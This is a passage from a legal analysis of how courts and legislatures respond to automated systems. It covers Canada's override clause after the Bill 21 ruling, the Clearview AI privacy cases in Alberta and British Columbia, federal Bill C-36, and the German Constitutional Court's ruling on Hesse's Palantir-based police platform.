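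Under the test in *G*, many governments should find it hard to obtain a suspension for an automated system. If caseworkers can check claims by hand, as they did before the province bought the model, an immediate ruling would do little harm beyond raising the government's costs. The government would have a better argument if the software calculated everyone's benefits and nobody could pay claimants on time without it. Police would probably argue that losing facial recognition searches endangers the public, but they investigated crimes without them until recently. A court could limit any suspension to investigations of the most serious offences.

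Exemptions raise a practical difficulty that G did not face. If police search a database of driving-licence photographs, they can remove one woman's picture from it. But a live camera system cannot exclude her unless it first recognises her, which requires keeping a record of her face. It is also hard to exempt one person from a model trained on her data along with everyone else's, though an official can disregard the model's score for her.

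### What the override protects, and for how long

The override applies to section 2 and sections 7 to 15, which contain most of the rights that automated systems put at risk. These rights include equality, protection from unreasonable search, and the freedoms of expression and peaceful assembly, which matter when police film a demonstration. The override does not apply to the right to vote, so a court could still strike down a law that let faulty software remove people from the electoral roll.

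In *Ford*, the Quebec sign case, the Supreme Court settled the formal requirements for the override. According to the legal blog ABlawg (2026), the legislature must expressly declare in a statute that the law will operate despite particular Charter provisions, and the override is not retroactive. If police had been running face searches for a year before the statute, people could still challenge those searches. Only a legislature can use the override, so a police force cannot apply it to its own policy.

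The five-year limit on an override matches the maximum term of a legislature, so voters should have a chance to choose new representatives before each renewal. If the legislature does not renew the override, the law remains, but the rights apply to it again and a court can strike it down.

Legislatures used the override only a few times between the late 1980s and 2018. *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) describes how Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have since attached it to laws on subjects ranging from strikes by education workers to health care for transgender young people.

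### Quebec's secularism law

Quebec's 2019 secularism law, commonly known as Bill 21, bars certain public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The province wrote the override into the law from the start, before any adverse ruling. On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court upheld most of the law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec*. The seven judges wrote four sets of reasons, totalling 955 paragraphs by the count in Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026).

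The Supreme Court of Canada's official summary, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), reports that six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the override validly. In CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026), Dale Smith quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner's explanation that the decision to use the override belongs to legislatures. In Wagner's view, a legislature does not need a previous court ruling or a pressing objective to use it, and does not have to justify its choice. The judges unanimously agreed that the law's ban on face coverings could not apply to members of Quebec's legislature, because it infringed the democratic rights in section 3, which the override does not cover.

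The judges also had to decide whether a court may issue a declaration of inconsistency, a statement that the law unjustifiably limits Charter rights even though the override keeps it in force. Four of the seven (Karakatsanis, Nicholas Kasirer, Sheilah Martin and Michelle O'Bonsawin) accepted that courts have this power. Wagner, Côté and Rowe disagreed.

A different majority of four declined to issue a declaration about Bill 21. Martin joined the three who denied the power to issue one, but her reason was that she would have struck the law down under section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women, and so saw no need for a declaration. Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin would have declared that parts of the law unjustifiably infringed freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality.

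Lawyers disagree about how firmly the case established the power. Mach treats the question as settled, and the official summary lists the power among the results. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, finds the answer unclear, because the Court records that the three judges who would have issued a declaration dissented on that point. Hartery argues that only Kasirer had to decide the matter, because the other three who accepted the power would have invalidated the law anyway, on grounds that the override could not block. Hartery's argument is a good reason for caution, although a lower court will find it hard to ignore the stated view of four Supreme Court judges.

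The Court will return to the question in *UR Pride*, a Saskatchewan case it has scheduled for two days in March 2027. In August 2023 the province adopted a policy requiring schools to get parental consent before using a new name or pronoun for a pupil under 16. UR Pride, an LGBTQ+ group, sued, and a judge halted the policy. According to paNOW's *Supreme Court to weigh in on Saskatchewan’s school pronoun case* (2025), the province turned the policy into a statute a month later and attached an override. The government argues that this leaves nothing for a court to decide. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Blakes' *Judicial Review Notwithstanding the Charter Notwithstanding Clause*. It held that the override gives legislatures the final say but that courts can still give their view.

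Hartery expects nine judges to hear the appeal. Martin left the Court on 30 November 2026, so the remaining judges from the Quebec case are split three to three on declarations. Either side would need two of the three judges who have not yet given a view.

### Whether the override ends the exchange or restarts it

The dialogue principle has always included the override as a way for legislatures to answer courts. Quebec used it in 1988 to reject a published ruling. A pre-emptive override leaves the legislature with no ruling to answer, so the first of the proposal's five premises fails. It also removes the main reason for a government to collect evidence, since no court can make the government show that a milder law would not work. For an automated system, that evidence might be the only serious account of how it treats people.

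Elections may not make up for the loss. Double Aspect predicts that declarations will have limited practical effect, and points out that Quebec voters re-elected the government that passed Bill 21. Rovinsky (2026) argues in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard* that accountability to voters can even help keep such a law in place when most of them support limiting a minority's rights. Prisoners, welfare claimants and criminal suspects are in much the same position as that minority.

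There are also reasonable arguments for declarations. Karakatsanis wrote that they can "promote democratic accountability" by showing citizens how their representatives have set rights aside. Shalini Konanur, whose legal clinic intervened in the Quebec case, told Mach that the prospect of a declaration gives public interest groups a reason to challenge laws they could not hope to overturn. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, condemns much of the Quebec judgment but thinks the majority was right about declarations, and hopes they will affect how provinces use the override.

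A court declaration and a compulsory renewal vote together create a new kind of round in the dialogue between courts and legislatures. Someone challenges the law, a court explains what is wrong with it, and the legislature must then vote again or lose the override's protection. Most valid statutes never face a second vote, no matter how much the software they govern has changed. An expiry date in an ordinary statute could also force a vote, without setting aside any rights.

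Even people who want an override to protect a law may feel pressure from the need to renew it. The Rassemblement pour la laïcité's *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), a statement by supporters of Bill 21, dismisses the judges' declarations as personal opinions without legal effect, but concedes that an override is no long-term solution because the legislature has to renew it every five years.

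The new kind of round works only if the court issues its declaration before the legislature votes on renewing the override. It could not have worked for Bill 21, because the Supreme Court ruled more than seven years after the law passed, and Quebec had already renewed the override once by then. The Saskatchewan case has moved faster. That province's override runs until autumn 2028, so a judgment on the March 2027 hearing could well come before the legislature has to decide on renewal.

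### A facial recognition law in its first five years

Suppose a province passes a law that lets police compare any camera image with every driver's licence photograph in the province, for any offence and without a warrant. The legislature attaches an override that names sections 2, 7, 8 and 15 of the Charter. Legislators have seen test results for version 1 of the software, which give an overall error rate but no figures for particular groups.

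In the first year, police photograph a demonstration and identify a woman who was standing near a broken window but did nothing wrong. She challenges the law. No court can strike it down for breaching the rights in those sections, so there is no ruling to suspend and no exemption for her to seek. She asks for a declaration of inconsistency, but she can get one only if the Supreme Court confirms in *UR Pride* that courts may issue them.

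She may also have arguments that the override does not affect. If the statute allowed searches only for serious offences and police used the software to investigate vandalism, they would have acted without authority. A narrowly written law therefore still limits the police while the override is in force. The law in this example authorises nearly everything, so this argument would not help her much. Provincial human rights and privacy statutes would also apply, unless the legislature had excluded them.

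In the second year, the police switch to version 2 of the software and connect live cameras in railway stations. They need no new vote, because the statute covers any camera image. The province's lawyers must decide whether to defend the law on its merits or argue only that the override makes the case pointless. If they offer no evidence, the judge may find the law unjustified without learning much about how the software works.

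Suppose the lawyers do offer evidence, and the judge rules in the middle of the third year. She declares that searching everyone's photograph for any offence without a warrant unjustifiably limits section 8 rights. She also finds that version 1 produced more false matches for Black people, and that this breached section 15. The police may lawfully continue searching the next morning. They might choose to seek warrants or retest the software, but the declaration does not require them to.

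An election follows in the fourth year. Most residents do not know when police have searched their photographs, so the judgment may be the fullest public account of the practice. An opposition party could promise a warrant requirement and cite the judge's reasons for it. The government could point to crimes that face searches had helped solve. The software would have wrongly matched few people, and many of them might not know it.

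Before the override expires at the end of the fifth year, the legislature could renew it with a short bill and leave the law unchanged. Or it could amend the law to require a warrant, limit searches to serious offences, and require a test of each new version for unequal errors, then let the override lapse so that a court could review the result. If it did nothing, the law would remain in force without the override's protection, and the woman or somebody else could ask a court to strike it down.

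In that later case, the finding about warrants would hold for any version of the software. But the finding about false matches concerned a model that the police had stopped using three years earlier, so somebody would have to test the current one. A legislature that renewed the override without such a test would be extending the law for another five years based on a debate about version 1.

Without the override, the judge could have struck the law down in the middle of the third year. If she had suspended the ruling for twelve months, the law would have ended in the middle of the fourth year unless the legislature replaced it or a court extended the suspension. The override keeps the law in force for a year and a half after that, or six and a half years if the legislature renews it.

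## The Clearview AI rulings and the Canadian legislative response

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, challenged Alberta's private-sector privacy law under the Charter. The province had not used the Charter's override to protect the law. In May 2025 a judge agreed that part of the law unjustifiably limited freedom of expression, but he upheld an order requiring the company to stop collecting images of Albertans' faces. The province has since consulted the public about a new privacy law but has not passed one.

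### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software crawls public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube and copies the faces it finds, along with each page's title, description and link. It measures every face and turns the measurements into a numerical code called a vector. When a client uploads a photograph, the software finds faces with a matching vector and returns those pictures with links to the pages they came from. The client, usually a police force or another public agency, can follow the links to learn more about the person. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Justice Iyer (2026) writes that the company does this without the knowledge or consent of the people in the pictures.

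After press reports about Clearview AI in early 2020, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation. (A privacy commissioner is an independent official who investigates breaches of privacy law.) Clearview had given trial accounts to the Calgary and Edmonton police and to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The company left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation.

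In February 2021 the commissioners reported that Clearview had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. It had not obtained consent, and a reasonable person would not consider its purpose appropriate. People had posted their pictures to keep in touch with friends or colleagues, not to help a company identify them for the police. The database included children, and most of the people in it would never have anything to do with a crime. The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting facial images of people there, and delete those it had. Clearview confirmed that it had left the Canadian market but called the other recommendations unjustified and impossible to carry out.

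The federal commissioner had no power to order compliance, but the three provincial commissioners did, and each issued an order in December 2021. Alberta's order, dated 7 December, made the three recommendations legally binding. Quebec's followed a week later and gave the company 90 days to destroy the vectors it had made without consent (Commission d'accès à l'information, *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques*). Clearview challenged all three orders in court.

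Clearview's claim that it could not comply was open to doubt. In litigation in Illinois, the company had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of that state's residents and to block clients from searching the faces it already held. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do the same there, but did not explain why.

### What the Alberta judge decided

Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations to obtain consent before they collect, use or disclose personal information. Their purpose must also be reasonable. Consent is unnecessary if the information is "publicly available", a term defined in a regulation under the act. When Clearview went to court, the definition covered information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper". The publication had to be open to the public, and it had to be reasonable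 to assume that the person had provided the information.

Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench, Alberta's superior trial court, first had to decide whether the act applied to Clearview, an American company. A province can regulate an outsider that has a real and substantial connection to it. Clearview argued that it had none because it was based in the United States and took most of its images from websites hosted outside Canada. But Feasby inferred that some of the images came from servers in Alberta. Clearview had also marketed its service to police there, and the order concerned information about Albertans. Clearview's departure made no difference, because otherwise any company could escape an investigation by leaving.

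The next dispute was over whether "publication" included social media. The commissioner had decided that it did not. Clearview replied that a list introduced by "not limited to" must be open. But courts usually read such a list as covering only things of the same kind as its examples, and the commissioners saw important differences between a newspaper and a page that its users fill and can change. They also reasoned that exceptions to privacy rights should be narrow because those rights are quasi-constitutional. Feasby held that this interpretation was reasonable. Clearview therefore needed consent, and he had to decide whether a law with such a narrow exception was constitutional.

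Clearview argued that it used the images to provide information to its customers, so restricting the collection of images restricted its expression. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that the Charter protects the possession of expressive material, because possessing it is closely tied to forming thoughts and opinions. Feasby extended this to gathering material. He accepted that the Charter may protect scraping, the automated copying of web pages, when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning". He did not discount Clearview's expression merely because it was commercial.

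This step in the judgment could have the widest consequences for AI. Many companies, including developers whose models answer questions, gather data to give their customers information. If gathering data for that purpose engages freedom of expression, a government that restricts it must be ready to justify the restriction in court.

Clearview conceded the first two steps of the Oakes test, that giving people some control over their personal information is an important objective and that requiring consent is a rational way to pursue it. The government lost on the remaining steps, minimal impairment and the balance of benefits and harms, because of the law's effect on ordinary search engines. Google also copies people's pictures and information from public websites, and it could not get consent from everyone whose picture it indexes. The exception to the consent requirement depended on where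 information came from, not on what a company did with it, so the law treated Google and Clearview alike.

The commissioner pointed out that a website's operator can opt out of Google's index but not Clearview's database. Feasby agreed that this distinguished the two companies, but the law still required both to obtain consent. He reasoned that people who post pictures without privacy settings expect search engines to find them, and sometimes want that. Consent gives people control, which supports their autonomy and dignity. But he found that the harm of requiring search engines to obtain consent outweighed this benefit, because they are an important way, perhaps the most important, that people find information online.

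Clearview had asked Feasby to declare three sections of the act unconstitutional. Extracts from the judgment published by the lawyer Barry Sookman show that Feasby granted a much narrower remedy, striking the list of examples from the regulation and the words that introduced it, including "not limited to". This widened the exception, because the examples had tied "publication" to print media. Without them, he wrote, the word takes its ordinary meaning, "something that has been intentionally made public". That includes pictures posted online without privacy settings.

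Clearview still had to comply with the order. Feasby described the act as using both a belt and suspenders, because it requires consent and, separately, a reasonable purpose. He had loosened the consent requirement, but the purpose requirement still applied, and he upheld the commissioner's finding that building a face database for sale was not a reasonable purpose. He also held that Clearview had created its own difficulty in separating Albertans' faces from everyone else's, and gave the company 50 days to report on its progress in complying.

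The purpose requirement makes the constitutional ruling easier to accept, because the act already contained a way of stopping Clearview without stopping Google. But it protects people differently from a consent rule, which sets out in advance what companies may not do. Feasby called the purpose analysis "individualized", so somebody has to investigate each company and decide whether its aims are reasonable. A smaller company that copies images of faces and attracts no press coverage might carry on for years.

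### A privacy law tested by the company it restricted

In the constitutional argument, Clearview was the party claiming a right. Albertans' privacy entered only as the objective of the law, which the government side had to defend. Nobody was in a position to ask whether the law protected people too little.

Clearview won this part of the case by showing how the law affected other companies. This argument was legitimate because, at the last step of the Oakes test, a court weighs a restriction's general effects, not just its effect on the challenger. As a result, a company with an unreasonable purpose obtained a looser rule for every organisation in the province. The law did have a real fault, and a company with money and a strong motive was perhaps the party most likely to expose it.

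The drawback is that such a case produces little of the evidence that would help a legislature draft a better exception. Google was not a party, and Feasby relied on the commissioner's file, an affidavit and judicial notice, which allows a judge to accept a fact as common knowledge without proof. That was enough to establish that people depend on search engines, but it gave the legislature little information about how different companies collect pictures, how long they keep them, or whether they could leave out people who object.

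The same act had already been through one round of court ruling and legislative response, after the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on a union that recorded people crossing its picket line. Feasby compared the two cases and found no more justification for restricting search engines than for restricting the union. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, used the word "again" in the headline of privacylawyer.ca's *Alberta's privacy law unconstitutionally violates freedom of expression* (2025).

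The second defeat counts against the proposal's fifth premise, that each round leaves the rule better informed. Alberta's 2014 amendment for unions did not widen the exception for public information. To write a broader amendment, the legislature would have had to consider who else collects information in public for harmless reasons, and search engines were already well known at the time.

### Search engines and the training of AI models

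Under the rule as Feasby rewrote it, a search engine does not need consent to index pictures that Albertans have put online without privacy settings. He did not decide whether an AI developer may copy the same material to train a model. Sookman thinks Feasby's reasons strongly suggest that it may, if its purpose is reasonable. In *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Teresa Scassa also considers it entirely possible that Feasby would allow it. She points out that people now use generative AI very widely, partly because search engines have built it in, and that asking everyone on the internet for consent would be impractical.

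The question mattered immediately because the same four commissioners were investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They had based their Clearview report on a narrow reading of "publicly available", and a court had now held that the Charter did not permit such a narrow exception in Alberta. Scassa expected this to leave them with a conundrum.

The new exception still applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person provided the information, a limit that matters more for AI training than for Clearview. Other people post much of what is online about a person, including party photographs, gossip, accusations and intimate pictures shared without consent. A program that copies whole websites cannot easily distinguish this material from what people chose to publish about themselves. Read strictly, the rule would still forbid much indiscriminate scraping, even by a developer with an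 acceptable purpose.

Scassa would prefer an exception for legitimate interests, like the one in European data protection law. It lets a company use personal data without consent if its interest is legitimate and outweighs the effect on the people concerned. European law combines this with other duties, such as assessing the risks of large-scale processing beforehand. Alberta's rewritten exception has no such duties. A judge could hardly have added them by deleting words from a regulation, so the legislature has good reason to take up the matter even though the ruling left it with a workable text.

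### British Columbia keeps nearly the same words

On 18 February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously upheld the province's order against Clearview. British Columbia's regulation defines publicly available information almost as Alberta's did, giving the same three examples of a magazine, a book and a newspaper. Iyer, writing for the three judges, accepted the commissioner's view that social media fall outside this definition because users create most of their content, whereas authors create most of what appears in a newspaper or book, even online. The judges also accepted that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, and rejected its argument that selling to the police made its purpose law enforcement.

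The judgment goes further than Alberta's on jurisdiction. Clearview said that collecting faces from British Columbia was incidental to its business because its crawler ignored location. Iyer concluded instead that a company whose product depends on collecting faces from everywhere, and which says it cannot leave a province out, has a substantial connection to each place it collects from. Otherwise any company that gathered personal information worldwide would be immune from local privacy laws. This reasoning would also help a province regulate an AI developer that trains its models on the whole web and has no office in Canada.

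The two provinces have different rules mainly because Clearview argued the cases differently. In Alberta it asked the court to declare the exception unconstitutional, while in British Columbia it argued only that the commissioner had ignored the Charter when interpreting the regulation. Iyer held that the Charter can guide interpretation only where a provision is ambiguous, and that the commissioner had evidently not found this one ambiguous. She cites Feasby on two other points but does not discuss his constitutional ruling, which nobody had asked the court to follow or reject.

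Scassa attributes the difference to a slight variation in the wording of the regulations. That seems to give the wording too much weight. Feasby's main objection was that the exception depended on the source of information and not on its use. British Columbia's exception works the same way, so a search company could make the Alberta argument there too.

The federal rule is open to the same challenge because it too covers information in "a publication, including a magazine, book or newspaper", if the person provided it. A trial judge in Alberta cannot bind courts elsewhere, but the law firm McInnes Cooper told clients soon after the judgment that it was noteworthy across Canada. Companies and commissioners outside Alberta therefore have to plan without knowing whether other courts will follow the ruling. This uncertainty began as soon as Feasby ruled, before any appeal court could review his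 decision.

Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case. It applied on 20 April, and both sides had filed their written arguments by early June (Supreme Court of Canada, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026). Even if the Court agrees to hear the case, it might not settle the question about expression, because Clearview did not challenge the regulation on that ground in the courts below. *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026) reports that Clearview's challenge in Quebec had not yet been decided on the merits in April 2026.

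### Alberta's reply so far

Alberta was already planning to reform the act when Feasby ruled. A review had recommended aligning the province's privacy laws more closely. The Government of Alberta's *Personal Information Protection Act engagement* traces the current effort to a public consultation in 2021 and notes that the act was last significantly updated in 2010. A further consultation ran from 2 February to 1 May 2026 and included an online survey open for about two weeks. The ministry also planned to consult the privacy commissioner that spring.

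No bill to amend the act appears to have followed by early December. On 23 November, the province introduced Bill 44, which would raise fines for misusing voters' personal information to as much as $1 million. The Government of Alberta's *Protecting personal information and public safety* (2026) describes the bill's measures on voter lists, policing, impaired driving and death investigations, but mentions no change to the private-sector privacy act.

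The government has two good reasons not to hurry. First, the ruling is under appeal. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* lists the appeal for 9 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have come out since. If the Court of Appeal restored the old definition, an amendment written to fit Feasby's ruling might be unnecessary. Second, the ruling left no gap for the legislature to fill, because Feasby edited one clause and the rest of the act works as before. In 2013, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down the entire act but delayed the effect for a year, so Alberta had to pass legislation or lose its privacy law.

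He also made it easy for the government to respond if it disliked the result. As he pointed out, the clause is in a regulation, which is easy to amend. The provincial cabinet can do that without a vote in the legislature, so Alberta could answer the ruling within weeks, but without the public debate that gives a legislative reply its democratic value. The harder choices, such as whether to adopt a legitimate interests exception and what duties to attach to it, belong in the act.

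### What federal Bill C-36 changes

In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace Canada's main private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. This is the third attempt in six years, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Bill C-11, introduced in 2020, died when the government called an election in 2021. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, died in committee when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

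Bill C-36 has no equivalent to the separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in its predecessor, Bill C-27, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The new bill would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, recognise privacy as a fundamental right and move private-sector enforcement to a new commissioner. Companies that make automated decisions would therefore have duties under the bill because they handle personal information, not because they use AI. A system that used no information about identifiable people would fall outside a privacy law of this kind.

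Bill C-36 came after the Alberta ruling but is not a response to it. Parliament cannot amend Alberta's regulation, no court has struck down the federal version, and the government had been trying to replace the federal act for almost five years before Feasby ruled. Even good rules on automated decisions would not address the ruling, because the case concerned how a company collects information, not its use of software to make decisions.

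A federal law would meet Feasby's objection if it let companies use public information for harmless purposes, such as ordinary searches, and kept a separate test for harmful ones. A law that kept the old list of magazines, books and newspapers would be open to a similar challenge. The proposed fundamental right to privacy could strengthen that challenge. The commissioners interpreted the exceptions narrowly because of the importance of privacy, and a statute that stressed its importance further would encourage them to continue. In Alberta, the court found this kind of narrow reading unconstitutional. Calling privacy fundamental in an ordinary statute would not place it above freedom of expression in the Charter.

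### How long the round has taken

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Four commissioners open a joint investigation |
| July 2020 | Clearview stops doing business in Canada |
| February 2021 | The commissioners report that it broke the law in all four jurisdictions |
| December 2021 | Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec issue their orders |
| December 2024 | A British Columbia judge upholds that province's order |
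| 8 May 2025 | Feasby strikes words from Alberta's regulation but upholds the order |
| February to May 2026 | Alberta consults on reforming its privacy act |
| 18 February 2026 | British Columbia's Court of Appeal upholds the order there |
| 20 April 2026 | Clearview asks the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case |
| June 2026 | The federal government introduces Bill C-36 |
| 9 October 2026 | Listed date of the Alberta appeal |

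Alberta's commissioner issued an order 22 months after the investigation began, and the court challenge took another 41 months. By early December 2026, nearly 19 months after the ruling, the province had not amended the act. If it passed a law by May 2027, its response would still be among the faster ones by the standards of Hogg and Bushell's survey.

Such surveys count from the ruling, which leaves out most of the delay. More than five years passed before Alberta's legislature had a judgment to respond to. In the meantime, Clearview's database grew from the more than three billion images described in the commissioners' 2021 report to 30 billion by 2023, according to Iyer.

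The growth did little to weaken the order against Clearview, because the objection to the company's purpose applied at least as strongly to 30 billion faces as to three billion. Feasby's comparison with search engines may become outdated sooner. He assumed that people could tell a regular search engine from a tool like Clearview's, and his new definition depends on what people expect to happen to pictures they post without privacy settings. If ordinary search engines began to identify strangers from a photograph, the legislature would have to decide whether people who had posted their pictures years earlier had accepted that use too.

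## The German exchange over automated police data analysis

The German state of Hesse rewrote its law on police data analysis less than five months after the Constitutional Court ruled against it. A challenge to the new version is now before the same court. No other case comes as close to a full round of dialogue between a court and a legislature over an automated system, but this one arose under Germany's Basic Law rather than the Charter. The Basic Law contains no override, and it lets people challenge a statute directly, before an official has used it against them.

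### The police platform in Hesse

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program made by the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. Hesse's police had kept their records in separate systems, each with its own users and rules. The new platform combined them so officers could search everything at once and see links between people, places and objects. The state government said useful leads had gone unnoticed in the old systems, and gave as its main example a nationwide series of murders by the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group.

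The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) describes how hessenDATA automatically took in three police databases and let officers add telephone records, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. One database held case files on everything from burglaries to traffic accidents, including the names of victims, witnesses and people who had filed complaints. The interior ministry told the judges that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had recorded was involved. A total of 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA by December 2022, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

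Hesse passed a law specifically for the platform in 2018. It allowed police to analyse data to avert a danger to certain legal interests or, as a precaution, to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. About 12,000 of the 14,000 cases were precautionary. Hamburg adopted nearly the same wording in 2019, but its police had never used the power. Eleven people challenged the two laws with the support of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organisation that brings test cases.

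The judges reviewed only the precautionary power, because the complainants had not argued the rest of their case in enough detail. So they did not decide whether the laws contained adequate safeguards against AI errors.

### Why linking old records needs its own justification

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over the use of their personal data. The police already held the records lawfully, but German law limited how they could reuse them. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an authority may reuse data for the task for which it collected them, or for a new purpose important enough to have justified collecting them.

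The judges held that this principle might not give enough protection against automated analysis. It dates from a time when officers compared files by hand, and the effort limited what they could learn. Software removes that limit and, by combining files, can reveal a person's movements, habits and relationships, or make a suspect of somebody who once witnessed an accident. The analysis is therefore a separate interference with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, and the state has to justify it as such.

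The judges accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, that the software helped to achieve it, and that no milder method would work as well. The laws failed at the last stage, where a court weighs the burden on people's rights against the benefit. The judges explained at length how a legislature could make the burden lighter. Without such an explanation, a ruling that the burden is too great could leave a legislature with no outline of a replacement, unlike the minimal impairment rulings that Hogg and Bushell found to be common in Canada.

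### Narrow powers or strict conditions

The seriousness of the interference depends mainly on which data the police may use and what the software may do with them. A legislature can limit the data, for example by excluding biometric records, anything from social media or data about witnesses. It can also limit the methods, for example by requiring a specific search term or by forbidding the software to rate how dangerous a person is. The more the legislature limits the analysis, the less strict the conditions for using the software need to be.

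| What the statute allows | What must be present before police may use it |
|---|---|
| Large amounts of data, or methods that can produce profiles and new suspects | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Analysis that is clearly less intrusive because of limits on data and methods | Either an identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or a particularly weighty interest to protect |
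| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, but more slowly | Possibly no more than the ordinary rules on reusing data require |

To establish an identifiable danger, police need facts that point to particular people and to a certain kind of incident within a foreseeable time, rather than just a general expectation of crime.

Suppose a state wants to use the software against a gang of burglars. Burglary mainly threatens property, so police could not normally use a broad power against it. But the state could create a narrower power that lets officers search only police records on suspects, using a specific search term, and see only direct matches. Officers could then use this power once they had facts pointing to a particular series of break-ins.

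The judges were especially cautious about self-learning systems because these can create their own profiles of suspects, which people may find hard to check. Police may use such systems only with special safeguards. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

The basic limits have to be in the statute itself. Hesse's police said they used the precautionary power in practice only when they suspected that somebody had committed a serious crime and expected similar ones to follow. The judges thought this practice could be a starting point for a narrower law, but the existing law did not mention it. The judges allowed the legislature to leave technical details to the authorities, because such rules need frequent updating, provided the authorities publish what they decide.

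The judges required publication because people rarely find out that police have analysed their data and so seldom sue, which gives courts few chances to clarify a vague power through individual cases. This is a problem for anyone who relies on court cases to improve the law. When police use a system secretly, a challenge to the statute itself may be the only way to start a round of dialogue between court and legislature.

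### Powers that the technology could not yet use

The governments also argued that their laws were less far-reaching than they looked, because no existing software could perform unlimited analysis. The judges did not examine whether this was true. They held that a law's severity depends on what it permits, even if police could use some of its powers only after further technical progress. It also made no difference that the police did not plan to use all the powers the law gave them. Hamburg's legislators had written "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis" to show that they did not mean self-learning algorithms, but the judges found that the change excluded nothing.

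This holding addresses part of the timing problem in the Canadian cases. In the earlier fraud model example, a court that asked which models the statute would allow, rather than how version 1 performed, would already be considering version 3 and versions nobody had built yet. Its ruling would remain useful until the legislature changed the law.

A government cannot defend a broad law in court by showing that its current software is limited. It has to write those limits into the law, and police who later want a more powerful tool must ask the legislature to allow it.

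The drawback is that a court can decide such a case without learning how well the software works. The judges did not need to know how often hessenDATA linked the wrong people, or whether it made more mistakes about one group than another. Such questions were central to *Ewert*, and answering them still requires testing the version in use. Reviewing the statute's reach is a good way to set the outer limits of a power, but a system that stays within those limits still needs to be checked.

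A state may also lose in court because its statute allows a use that the state never intended. This seems a minor drawback, because adding a sentence to the statute to rule out that use would solve much of the problem.

### One law void, the other on conditions

An unconstitutional law in Germany is normally void, and the judges applied this rule to the law in Hamburg, where police had no apparent plans to use the power. In Hesse, where police used it every day, the judges let the law stay in force until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. That gave the legislature about seven and a half months.

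A suspended declaration in Canada usually leaves the defective law unchanged, but Hesse's police could use their defective law only under interim conditions. They needed specific facts to suspect that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, physical safety or the security of the state. An officer had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data were suitable. The police could not use data from phone tapping, undercover agents or similarly intrusive methods.

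The judges based these conditions on the practice the police had described, which made it harder to call the conditions unworkable. The ban on data from intrusive methods may have been an exception. Everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that police were not labelling data in the case files by source, so it was unclear how they could reliably filter out the forbidden material.

The judges added that the conditions did not predetermine the new law, so Hesse could choose any combination of limits and thresholds that satisfied the judgment. Without that statement, the state might have copied the conditions into its statute as the safest option, and the court would in effect have written the law. Hesse also had a strong reason to act, because the police had lost part of their power and would lose the rest of the precautionary power in September.

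### Hesse's new law and the second complaint

Hesse's new law took effect on 12 July 2023, about eleven weeks before the deadline. The second constitutional complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024), sets out what changed. The law now has three grounds for analysis instead of two, including one for an identifiable danger. It lists the types of police records that officers may use. It completely excludes data from bugged homes and from remote searches of computers, and its wording also excludes case-file data on uninvolved people. Officers must give reasons for each use, the system must log access, and the police force's own data protection officer can make spot checks.

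Singelnstein, a law professor who represents six complainants, nevertheless calls the changes a wordy sham restriction, borrowing another scholar's description. The list of records covers most of what the police hold, and each category can contain many kinds of data. The law also leaves much to an administrative regulation, including who may see which data and how staff label the data. Singelnstein argues that the legislature has stretched the court's permission to delegate technical details to cover decisions it should have made itself.

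Hesse has a reasonable answer to at least part of this criticism. The judges had said that technical rules need frequent updating and that authorities could write them. The new law also allows fewer officers to have access as the amount of data they may see increases, and it requires a weightier reason for more complex analysis. Both principles resemble the court's scale. The state wanted to keep hessenDATA in use, and the court had accepted that such a platform could be lawful.

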